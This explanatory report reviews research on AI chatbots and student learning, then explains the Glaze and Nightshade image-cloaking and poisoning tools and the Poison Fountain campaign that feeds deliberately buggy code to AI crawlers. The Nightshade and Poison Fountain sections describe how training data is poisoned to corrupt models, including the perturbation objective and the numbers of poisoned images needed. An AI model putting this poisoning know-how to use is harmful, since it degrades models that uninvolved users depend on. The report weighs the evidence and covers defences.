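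If students use AI at home, their homework marks measure only how well they perform with its help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After the students took up AI, their homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell. The researchers did not assign AI use at random, so other differences between students may explain part of the result.

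In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated their review of the studies that can best show cause and effect. They found 52 such studies, up from 20 in March, and 42 of the 52 were about students' own use of AI. They concluded that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, but that neither use helps consistently.

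### The Turkish high school experiment

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 during four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised and took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

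The classes differed only in how they practised. The researchers randomly assigned them to use textbooks and notes, a plain chatbot or a chatbot that gave hints. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but the one that gave hints also had the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes and instructions never to reveal the full answer.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
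| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The chatbot scores come from adding the estimated effects to the textbook group's average.)

Exam scores fell by 5.4 percentage points, though given the margin of error the true effect could be from about 1 to 10 points. People often quote this as a 17% fall, which can be mistaken for 17 percentage points. The hint-giving chatbot did no detectable harm, but pupils who used it learned no more than those with textbooks.

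The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives good evidence that pupils were copying. The message they most often sent to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. The researchers found no sign that pupils did especially badly on the exam problems that matched the chatbot's mistakes, as would be expected if its faulty reasoning had misled them. Pupils also misjudged their progress. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving one thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

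The experiment covered only one school. Each exam came straight after the practice, so the results do not show what pupils remembered months later. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of giving the chatbot the teachers' solutions.

### What the MIT brain study can show

The MIT study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), has had more publicity than the Turkish one but is much weaker evidence about schools. The researchers asked 54 students and staff from five Boston-area universities to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Participants wrote three essays over four months, with 20 minutes for each, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

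The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and estimated connectivity, which is roughly how closely the signals from different parts of the brain vary together. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT.

One would expect less brain activity in ChatGPT users if they were doing less of the composing. The reduced activity does not show damage to their brains, and it does not directly measure learning. People can also show less brain activity on a task because they have become good at it.

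Walker and colleagues report that 83% of the ChatGPT group could not quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% of the others. In groups of 18, that means 15 people compared with two. People have little reason to remember sentences they did not write, so this mostly shows that the ChatGPT users had not written much of their essays.

Kosmyna and colleagues also suggest that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt", which makes it harder to think without AI later. They tested this only in the fourth session, with 18 participants. Those who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone had weaker connectivity in some frequency bands. However, this was their first unaided essay in the study, whereas the tool-free group had already written three, so a lack of practice might explain the difference. In a published comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative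 reading of the results.

### Do better models change the result?

AI models no longer get half of their maths answers wrong. But if the Turkish pupils did worse because they copied answers, a more accurate chatbot would not necessarily help them and might make copying more tempting.

Experiments with newer models have found the same problem. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 people 15 fraction problems. About half could use GPT-5 for the first 12, and nobody had help with the last three. Those who had used GPT-5 did worse on the last three and were more likely to give up. The test was very short and came immediately after the help ended, so annoyance at losing the tool may explain some of the effect.

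*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 participants. Those with AI scored 89% on a programming task, against 69% for those without. In a quiz on the material 48 hours later, the AI group scored 39% and the others 52%. The AI group had already been behind by about as much at the end of the first session, so its members had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

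Immediate answers can sometimes help students more than hints. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 199 American college students received feedback from GPT-5. Some immediately got the correct answer with an explanation, while others got encouragement and hints first. The students who got the answer immediately scored higher on a later test. They had already submitted their own work and could compare it with the answer, whereas many of the Turkish pupils asked for the answer instead of making an attempt.

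*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) also suggests that how students use AI may matter. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. The AI group did better on an unaided test, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them. However, the students chose how to use AI, and the more motivated ones may have chosen tutoring.

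### Trials that found gains

One recent school trial that found a gain took place in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes, whom the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials, lists as aged 13 to 15. For eight weeks, some teachers used Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons, in a mode that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Their pupils' scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how spread out the pupils' scores are.)

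Google makes Gemini and helped run the trial, though it registered its plans in advance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. The pupils also worked in pairs on objectives set by teachers who had received training, so the chatbot may not account for all of the effect.

A trial in Tennessee is more relevant to New York and Los Angeles. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year study of pupils in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in maths at 18 public schools. Some used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which withholds answers. The others had their usual remedial lessons, which included other maths software. The Khanmigo group gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

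Even that small gain may not have come from the AI, because earlier research found a similar gain from Khan Academy without it. Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

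A second Tennessee experiment gave more than 6,000 pupils the same maths software, either with or without AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that pupils with AI worked more slowly but recovered better from mistakes. A week later, the clearest benefit was on one practised question, among pupils who had been required to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Of these pupils, 40.2% of those with AI answered the question correctly, against 37.0% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

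AI can also choose what pupils practise. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung et al., 2026), 770 Taiwanese high-school students used the same chatbot tutor for a programming course. For some, an algorithm picked each problem to suit the student, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence. Students given tailored problems scored 0.15 SD higher on an unaided exam, equivalent by the paper's estimate to as much as six to nine months of schooling. Because every student had the chatbot, the trial does not show whether the chatbot itself improved learning.

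The table shows these results on one scale. Its last column gives the percentile rank of a pupil who would otherwise be at the 50th percentile.

| Trial | AI use tested | Compared with | Effect on test scores | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | AI help with a programming task | No AI | −0.77 SD after 48 hours | 22nd |
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chatbot | Textbooks and notes | −0.19 SD | 42nd |
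| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Usual remedial lessons | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | 52nd–53rd |
| Chung and colleagues | Personalised order of problems | Fixed order, same chatbot | +0.15 SD | 56th |
| Google | Gemini in teacher-led lessons | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD | 60th |

The effect sizes are only roughly comparable, because a short quiz on the exact material of one lesson tends to show larger effects, good or bad, than a broad test at the end of a term.

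### The ages researchers have studied

Most of the evidence comes from teenagers and university students. None of the 42 studies of student use in the Stanford review focused on children below sixth grade, the year most American pupils turn 12. New York's moratorium covers children from age two through eighth grade, so only its three oldest grades have much direct evidence.

The youngest children in any of the 42 studies were the fifth-graders in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026), a study of the maths platform ALEKS. It compared problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with problems based on graphs, which were harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when they were unsupervised. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on those problems fell by about 25% relative to the graph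 problems. At that rate, a student who would have got 70% right would get about 64%.

Existing research on elementary pupils provides little evidence about harm. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator, a tutoring research group at Stanford, describes trials of an AI reading tutor in two school districts. When pupils worked alone, 40% to 47% never opened the tutor, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. Encouragement from human tutors increased use, but pupils' reading did not improve. Pupils used the tutor so little that the trials were unlikely to detect either harm or much benefit.

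AI use may do more harm at younger ages. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on primary maths, argues that young children are less able to judge what a chatbot tells them because they are still developing an awareness of their own thinking. They are also learning to read and do arithmetic, which nearly all of their later schooling depends on. A 16-year-old who skips some practice on one topic probably loses less.

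But the harm in the Turkish school came from students asking for answers, and a six-year-old reading aloud to a tutoring program has no answers to copy. Young children also have less homework, and a teacher usually chooses their software. The benefits might be smaller for them too. If 12-year-olds in Tennessee rarely asked Khanmigo a mathematical question, children who are still learning to write probably won't ask more.

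### What schools can conclude

The evidence is strong enough to justify a secondary school keeping answer-giving chatbots out of practice work. The school could still allow some AI explanations and let pupils check an answer after a serious attempt. It should also assess pupils on what they can do unaided, since pupils in these studies often enjoyed AI or felt they were learning from it when they weren't.

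Hint-based tutors look safe for teenagers in supervised lessons, but a district has little reason to expect much from them. Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per pupil per year in Tennessee, far less than a human tutor. A district considering a similar product could first ask whether ordinary practice software would work as well. The National Student Support Accelerator advises schools to prefer AI that helps human tutors, for which the evidence is better.

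No experiment shows that eighth grade is the right cutoff. American evidence for grades 6 to 8 suggests small gains or none from hint-based tutors, so concern about learning is a weak reason for New York to keep those tools from a 13-year-old. There is almost no evidence for six-year-olds, so the city has to decide who should carry the burden of proof. The moratorium will appeal to people who think companies should show that a product works before children use it, but not to those who think teachers should be free to try things unless they are known to cause harm.

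If the Tennessee results are typical, going without AI tutoring for a year does a pupil little harm. The pupil loses a few percentile places at most, and probably fewer if they use similar software without AI. The loss could be larger for children who would have had the kind of well-run lessons Google tested.

A full ban like Los Angeles's goes further than the learning experiments justify, because it removes tools that did no detectable harm along with those that did. Administrators could still defend it as easier to enforce, since a teacher with 30 pupils cannot check whether each one is asking for a hint or an answer.

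Both districts still let teachers use AI, which can also affect pupils. In an experiment with 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey, some got an AI assistant for a semester. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Alp Sungu, who led the work, told FutureEd, an education policy group, that teachers were potentially using AI as a "material generating machine".

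### Privacy and emotional reliance

Some objections to AI in schools would remain even if it taught well. Fairplay bases its call for a five-year pause partly on pupils' privacy and mental health. Even an excellent AI tutor might send a company a record of a child's voice, mistakes and private worries, and parents cannot easily refuse software that a class requires. A district can address much of the privacy problem by limiting what suppliers may collect and keep. Privacy is therefore a good reason to reject products whose makers refuse such limits, but not all student-facing AI.

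Emotional reliance is harder to address in a contract. The National Student Support Accelerator says that young people are rapidly forming more emotional bonds with AI, and considers the effect on their development an open question. The Stanford review includes two trials, lasting two and six weeks, in which university students used AI designed for emotional or social support. Participants improved in areas such as resilience and social confidence, but the six-week trial found no significant improvement in depression, anxiety or stress. New York's ban on companion chatbots in every grade is therefore a precaution, but it is easy to defend because schools do not need those products to teach.

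## Glaze and Nightshade: altering images against AI training

Artists who object to generative AI can alter the images they post online with two free programs from the University of Chicago. Glaze is designed to hide an artist's style from models that train on the images, and Nightshade is designed to corrupt those models for all their users. Both worked well in their makers' tests, but other researchers have since removed most of the protection, and nobody appears to have shown publicly that either program damaged a commercial model.

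### How a change too small to notice can mislead a model

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 512 pixels wide and 512 high has 786,432 of them, because each pixel needs one number for red, one for green and one for blue. Image models mostly work with a shorter list, called the picture's features. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, a part called the feature extractor computes 16,384 features from the pixels of a picture that size.

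During training, the model learns to produce, from a picture's caption alone, features that match the picture's. When a user types "a dog in the snow", the model produces features for those words and turns them into pixels. Someone who changes the features of enough training pictures captioned "dog" changes what the model draws when a user asks for a dog.

A barely visible change to a picture can change its features a lot. Suppose, to simplify, that one feature is a weighted sum of all 786,432 numbers, and that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. If someone randomly raises or lowers each number by 1 (on a scale from 0 to 255), most of the changes cancel out and the feature typically moves by about 0.9. If they raise by 1 every number with a positive weight and lower by 1 every number with a negative weight, the feature moves by about 786. A person would struggle to tell either altered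 picture from the original. Real feature extractors are more complicated, but a program with access to one can work out whether to raise or lower each number.

### Why artists wanted Glaze

The Chicago researchers had already used this idea against facial recognition. Their program Fawkes alters photographs of faces so that recognition software learns the wrong features for a person. The artist Kim Van Deun emailed the lab to ask whether Fawkes could also protect art, according to Chicago Magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*.

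The researchers then joined online meetings of professional artists. At one, Ben Zhao, who leads the lab, suggested a tool for tracking how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profits. Chicago Magazine reports that the painter Karla Ortiz instead wanted something that would produce bananas if anyone put her name in a prompt. Ortiz was one of the three artists behind the January 2023 lawsuit against image-generator companies.

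By then, imitating a particular artist had become easy. A Reddit user had trained a model to copy the illustrator Hollie Mengert and shared it publicly. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that an imitator needed as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The technique is called fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on a small set of examples.

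Their survey of 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, shows why many did not take their work offline. More than 95% of the artists posted work online, which is how most independent artists find customers. Of those, 53% had already posted less or removed work because of AI, or expected to, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly harm their careers. About 97% of artists expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure.

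Many participants objected less to AI art itself than to companies taking their work without permission or payment. One said they would have "no problem" with AI if companies asked artists and paid them. (Artists who were active in the dispute circulated the survey through their own networks, so it probably overstates how worried artists in general were.)

### How Glaze computes a cloak

Fawkes protected art poorly. Facial-recognition features mostly describe a person's identity, but an image model's features also describe objects, positions and colours. If a cloak shifts all of them, most of its changes are wasted on features unrelated to style.

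Glaze gets around this by first using an AI model to redraw the artwork in a different style, for example as a Van Gogh oil painting, with the same subject and layout. It then looks for a small change to the original that gives it nearly the same features as the redrawn version. In symbols, it solves

$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)$ subject to $|\delta| < p$

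where $x$ is the original artwork, $\delta$ is the change to its pixels, $\Phi$ is the feature extractor, $\Omega(x,T)$ is the artwork redrawn in the target style $T$, and $p$ is the limit on visible change. In words, Glaze makes the features of the altered artwork as close as it can to those of the redrawn one, without letting the alteration become too visible.

An example with only two features shows why the redrawn version helps. Suppose the first feature describes the brushwork and the second describes the subject, and that the original artwork scores (2, 7). The redrawn version might score (9, 7), because only the style has changed. Glaze then has nothing to gain from altering the second feature and can spend all of its visible change on the first. If it moves the artwork to (7, 7), a model that trains on it will see a brushstroke much closer to Van Gogh's. (The features in a real model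 have no such neat labels.)

To find $\delta$, Glaze starts with the original and takes 500 small steps, each of which reduces the sum

$\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\|^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\ 0\big)$

LPIPS is a standard estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. The second term is zero while the change stays within the limit and grows once the change exceeds it, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the program penalises the excess. The whole process took 1.2 minutes per picture on a good graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

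The target style has to differ enough from the artist's own. An Impressionist painting cloaked as Fauvism might lead a model to produce pictures that most people would still take for the artist's work. Glaze therefore ranks candidate styles by how far their features are from the artist's and picks one at random from between the 50th and 75th percentiles.

### What artists thought of the results

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze by fine-tuning models on cloaked art and asking artists to compare the imitations with the real work. The artists rated the protection successful or very successful 93.3% of the time when the art was cloaked, compared with 4.6% when it was not. These percentages measure artists' opinions, not the share of imitation attempts that failed. Artists also counted an ugly or garbled imitation as a success for Glaze, which is reasonable because a forger could not sell it.

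The main tests used a limit of 0.05 on visible change ($p$). More than 92% of artists said they would post work altered that much. Raising the limit to 0.2 increased the success rating only to 96.1% and made the change plainly visible. About a third of artists would still have posted the result. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection."

Artists cannot cloak copies of their work that other people already have, but in a test where only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time. This is plausible because a model trained partly on cloaked pictures blends two styles, and even a slight blend can spoil an imitation. A facial-recognition program outputs a single name, which a similarly slight shift may not change.

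The researchers also tried Glaze on Scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained models to imitate pictures that customers uploaded. Raters judged the protection successful there too, in more than 92% of their ratings, even though the researchers did not know which model or method the service used.

Glaze's developers warned from the start that a future countermeasure might defeat it and expose art it had protected. The program had 740,000 downloads by June 2023, three months after its release.

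### How Nightshade turns dogs into cats

According to Longreads' *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), the Glaze team soon realized that protecting artists one at a time would not stop companies from scraping art without consent. Glaze makes it harder to fine-tune a model on one artist's work, but it depends on the artist having cloaked much of what the imitator will use. A company training a new model collects hundreds of millions of pictures, so one artist's cloaked work hardly affects the result.

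Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that an attacker who wants to spoil what a model learns about "dog" only has to outweigh the pictures of dogs, which make up a tiny part of the whole collection. Poisoning such a large collection had also long seemed impossible, because older attacks on simpler models needed about one poisoned example for every five clean ones. For a big image model, that would mean more than 100 million poisoned pictures.

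The crudest way to do this is to post pictures of cats with captions that call them dogs. In the tests, 500 to 1,000 such pictures were enough to make a model draw cats when asked for dogs. But a company can easily find them, because software can check whether a caption matches its picture.

Nightshade makes the mismatch hard to see. It starts with a photo of a dog, correctly captioned as a dog, and has an image model generate a typical picture of a cat. It then uses nearly the same calculation as Glaze to alter the photo's pixels slightly, until the photo's features are close to those of the cat picture. A person still sees a dog, but a model that trains on the altered photo learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

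A poisoned picture also has more influence than an ordinary one. Real photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose, lighting and background, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's pictures all push it towards the same typical cat. With 50 of them, the poisoned models drew the wrong thing 70–80% of the time, and with 200, more than 84% of the time.

The damage also spread to related words, so a user could not avoid it by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky" instead. The table shows how often a poisoned Stable Diffusion XL model produced images that a classifier did not recognise as what the prompt asked for.

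| Relation to the poisoned word | Average number of concepts | Wrong after 100 poisoned images | Wrong after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Very close | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| Close | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| Distant | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Unrelated | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

In these tests, poisoning one word did not measurably raise errors on unrelated words above the clean models' rate of up to 8%. But when the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, the model's pictures became worse in general, including those of seashells, which they had not targeted. With 500 or more concepts poisoned, the model produced something close to random noise.

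However, disabling a whole model takes far more poisoned images than corrupting its output for one word. Poisoning the 250 concepts took 25,000 images, and the researchers updated the model with only 100,000 clean ones. That is one poisoned image for every four clean ones, about the same proportion as in the older attacks.

### How many poisoned images a large model would need

News coverage of Nightshade focused on how few altered images it needed, such as 50 or 100. Those figures come from small training runs, in which the researchers trained one model from scratch on 1 million images and updated three existing models with 100,000 images each. A company might train on several hundred million.

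Shan and colleagues also measured how the number grows. In the model they trained from scratch, an attack on a concept needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to that concept. They counted how common various concepts were in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned images. If the 2% rule also holds at that size, which nobody has tested, an attacker would need the following numbers:

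| Concept | Share of images, including related words | Clean images out of 600 million | Poisoned images needed (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |
| Night | 1.69% | 10.1 million | 203,000 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,600 |
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 |

The word "dog" appears with about 0.1% of the images, or 600,000. An attack on it would need at least 12,000 poisoned images in the training data, and more once pictures of puppies and wolves are counted. An attacker would have to post many more than that, because a crawler will miss some of them.

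A single artist therefore has little chance of spoiling even a rare concept in a model trained from scratch on that scale. A few thousand artists who all poisoned "fantasy" might manage it, as might a film studio with a large archive. A company that regularly updates an existing model with small batches of new pictures is more exposed, since 100 images worked in that situation. After the researchers poisoned one model with 500 images and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

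### Removing the perturbations

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They took protected pictures by ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, cleaned them with publicly available image-processing software, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the cleaned pictures. Paid online workers then compared each imitation with one made from the same artist's unprotected work and said which was better.

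If the protection had no effect, the workers would choose the imitation made from protected art 50% of the time, and if it worked perfectly, they would almost never choose it. With the best cleaning method, they chose it more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever of the three tools was used, so little of the protection remained. The tools protected living artists who were rare in the model's training data no better than famous dead artists.

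Glaze also did worse than expected when nobody tried to remove it. When Hönig and colleagues used a standard fine-tuning program slightly different from the Glaze team's, the workers preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glazed art, whereas the original Glaze results implied at most 10%. That may be more worrying for artists than the cleaning, because a forger could get the same result by accident.

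The study's judges were not artists, and most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that might show the tools' limits. Professional artists might have noticed flaws that the workers missed, but most of an artist's customers are not artists either.

In its reply, the Glaze team confirmed that the cleaning had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2. The team argued that cleaning also destroys detail in the original art, especially in faces and in heavily textured or high-contrast work. Flat, smooth styles such as anime and cartoons are easier to clean, so Glaze protects them less. The team quickly released version 2.1, with changes meant to resist the attack.

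The two groups disagree most about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its program to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful although people keep finding ways around them. Hönig and colleagues reply that an artist can't improve a picture's cloak once a forger has downloaded it, while the forger can wait for a better way to remove the cloak.

The comparison with spam filters is weak here, because an updated filter protects all future email, while an updated Glaze can't protect pictures that have already been copied. It can still protect an artist's new work. More than 40% of surveyed artists with work online expected to increase the amount by more than 25% within a year. Most artists also said their style had changed during their career, and about half of those were less concerned about someone copying an old style. Updates help least for established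 artists who have a settled style and hundreds of old pictures online.

Whether Glaze makes an artist safer also depends on what they would do without it. Artists who would post their work anyway lose only a few minutes and a little image quality by using it, but those who post only because they trust Glaze are worse off if it fails. There may be many artists in this position, since about half of those surveyed with work online expected to post less or take work down.

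In August 2025, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a program that learns to detect the perturbations each tool adds. The protection tools are free, so anyone can make as many protected pictures as they need to train it. LightShed identified 99.98% of the pictures altered by Nightshade without flagging any clean ones, and could then remove the poison. It also worked on Glaze and several other tools.

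The Nightshade team had tested similar defences and thought they were weak. Its check for mismatched captions found only 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. A company using that check on 600 million images would discard about 60 million clean ones. If LightShed performed as well on the web as it did in the laboratory, it would miss only two or three of the 12,500 poisoned dragon images.

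The researchers wanted to warn artists that they were still at risk, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. They share LightShed's code only for research, so a casual imitator cannot simply download it, but an AI company could build its own version.

By 2026 an imitator may not have needed a special program to defeat the protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that ordinary AI image editors could do it. It warns that the problem may grow as these models improve. That would favour imitators, because companies improve their editors anyway, while the cloak on an old picture does not change.

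Hönig and colleagues had found that protection varied a lot between artists, who had no way to check how well it worked for them. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026) presents a method intended to predict this for each artwork and choose the protection to suit it. The paper tested six protection methods at nine strengths on 300 artworks, for a total of 16,200 protected pictures, and used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022, to imitate each one. The six methods did not include Glaze or Nightshade. Artists would still need to know how well the predictions hold for newer models and for imitators who try to remove the protection first.

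In November 2026, the Glaze website offered version 2.2, which it advertised as supporting newer graphics cards. It still listed 2.1 as the version with changes to resist an attack.

### Raising the price of scraping

Nightshade could be useful to artists without destroying anyone's model. Shan and colleagues argue that artists can ask companies not to use their work, but cannot make them comply or even find out whether they have. Large companies have promised to respect such requests, while smaller ones have little reason to. Poisoned images would make ignoring the requests more expensive, and if the expense were high enough, a company would rather pay for a licence or leave the artist's work alone.

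A company that discovers its finished model has been poisoned can go back to an older version, or remove the bad images and train again. Retraining can be expensive. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of graphics processor time to train, at a cost of around $600,000.

If the company instead looks for poison before training, it has to check every picture. If each check takes one second of the same computing time, checking 600 million images would take about 167,000 hours and cost roughly $670,000, more than training the model. At a hundredth of a second per image, the cost falls to about $6,700, a negligible amount for a serious company. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on how fast detection becomes.

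Nightshade could still help artists even if poisoned pictures are easy to detect. The Nightshade team points out that a company which finds a poisoned picture and throws it out has done what the artist asked, so Nightshade works as a "do not train" label that the company has to take seriously. This is a good argument against programs that only detect poison, but it is weaker against LightShed, which can clean the picture so that the company doesn't need to throw it out.

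Cleaning could still carry a legal risk, because a company that deliberately removed an artist's protection would struggle to claim that it did not know the artist objected. How much this matters depends on whether courts decide that training on the work was illegal.

Glaze and Nightshade should be judged by different standards. Glaze has to protect an artist's own pictures from anyone who wants to copy them, and one skilled forger can defeat it. Nightshade could fail against most companies and still be worthwhile if it persuaded a few to buy licences. But it would also harm people who had scraped nothing, such as a student using a free model that someone else had trained on poisoned pictures. Poison Fountain, which feeds corrupted text and code to crawlers, raises the same problem.

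### Has Nightshade damaged a commercial model?

No public evidence shows that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model. Shan and colleagues tested it in the laboratory, on a model they had trained themselves and three open ones. The test on Scenario.gg used a commercial service, but it showed that Glaze could prevent an imitation, not that it could damage a model other customers use.

Companies would have good reason to keep quiet if poisoned images had affected their models. They rarely publish their training data, and they could discard a damaged version of a model before release. Shan and colleagues also told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing their work, which gave those companies time to prepare.

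AI image generators show no obvious harm from poisoning. In March 2025, more than a year after Nightshade's release, OpenAI added an image mode to ChatGPT that became famous for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. According to LightShed's website, OpenAI later blocked some requests for the styles of living artists by restricting prompts, so the model could evidently still imitate a style. Poisoning had therefore not crippled one of the most popular image generators, though it might have slightly damaged its pictures of rarer concepts or forced OpenAI to spend more on filtering.

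Download figures show demand for these tools among artists, but they don't measure how many poisoned images are online. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in five days, according to the University of Chicago's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (30 January 2024). By 2025, Glaze and Nightshade together had more than 8.8 million downloads. The number of regular users must be much smaller, because one artist may download several versions and many probably tried a program once and stopped.

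Even millions of poisoned pictures might have little effect unless artists coordinated which concepts to target. If each of Nightshade's first 250,000 downloads had led to ten poisoned pictures online, there would be 2.5 million. Spread evenly across the 22,833 different English words in LAION-Aesthetic's captions, that is about 110 per word, far below the 1,400 that the 2% rule gives for "alien". Some concepts, such as dragons, would get a larger share because artists draw them more often, but a crawler would also have to find the pictures and the company would have to fail to detect them.

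Researchers could test for damage directly by asking artists to poison one unusual concept, waiting for companies to release new models, and checking whether those models produced worse images of it than of similar concepts that nobody had poisoned. A clear result would be much better evidence than the number of downloads.

### Similar tools for music

According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), HarmonyCloak, a tool for instrumental music, adds noise that listeners cannot hear but that brings a music model's error on the recording close to zero. Music models learn by correcting their errors, so a model with almost nothing to correct learns very little about the music's structure or style.

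Glaze, by contrast, makes a model learn the wrong style. A musician who only wants to keep their work out of a model may prefer HarmonyCloak's approach, because it is not meant to make the model worse. But it probably has the same long-term weakness, since a musician cannot change the noise in a recording after someone has downloaded it. Hönig and colleagues expect their conclusions about pictures to apply to audio and video too.

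Musicians can also watermark their work, which might let them detect later whether a model was trained on it. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (Epple, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on music containing hidden audio watermarks with models trained on the same kind of music without them. Some watermarks that people could not hear still changed the models' output noticeably. A musician would not have a version of a company's model trained without the watermarks for comparison, so a small change would be much harder to prove. If that problem can be solved, watermarks could support a claim for payment, which is close to what Zhao first offered the artists.

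Musicians have fewer options once a company has finished training its model. *No Encore* (2025) tested existing methods for removing the influence of particular recordings from a trained music model. The methods did not work well and also made the model worse at producing the music it was meant to retain.

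## Poison Fountain: spoiling text and code for AI crawlers

Text and code are easier to poison than pictures because nobody has to calculate a perturbation. A website owner can publish something wrong and wait for a crawler to collect it. Since January 2026 an anonymous group called Poison Fountain has supplied owners with faulty code to publish. Its founders want to damage AI models in general, but there is no public evidence that they have damaged any. Supporters of poisoning often cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model, but it tested a much narrower effect than general damage.

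### An anonymous campaign against machine intelligence

The Register, a technology news site, appears to have published the first news report on Poison Fountain, on 11 January 2026. Futurism followed a day later and quoted the project's website. The founders write that they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who now warns about the technology, that machine intelligence is "a threat to the human species". They add that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

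The group offers links that site owners can put in their pages, hidden from human visitors. A crawler that follows one receives code containing logic errors and other bugs. A program might, for example, check every item in a list except the last. A model trained on enough of this code would presumably write code with similar bugs.

The Register's source said that the founders work for major US AI companies. That claim rests on the source alone and would make the campaign sound more credible, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. The source also said, "What's left is weapons," arguing that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

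A company could satisfy most artists who use Nightshade by paying them or leaving their work alone, while Poison Fountain's founders would be satisfied only if it gave up on AI. The site owners who use the group's code, however, may have much more ordinary complaints.

### Ignored requests and heavy traffic

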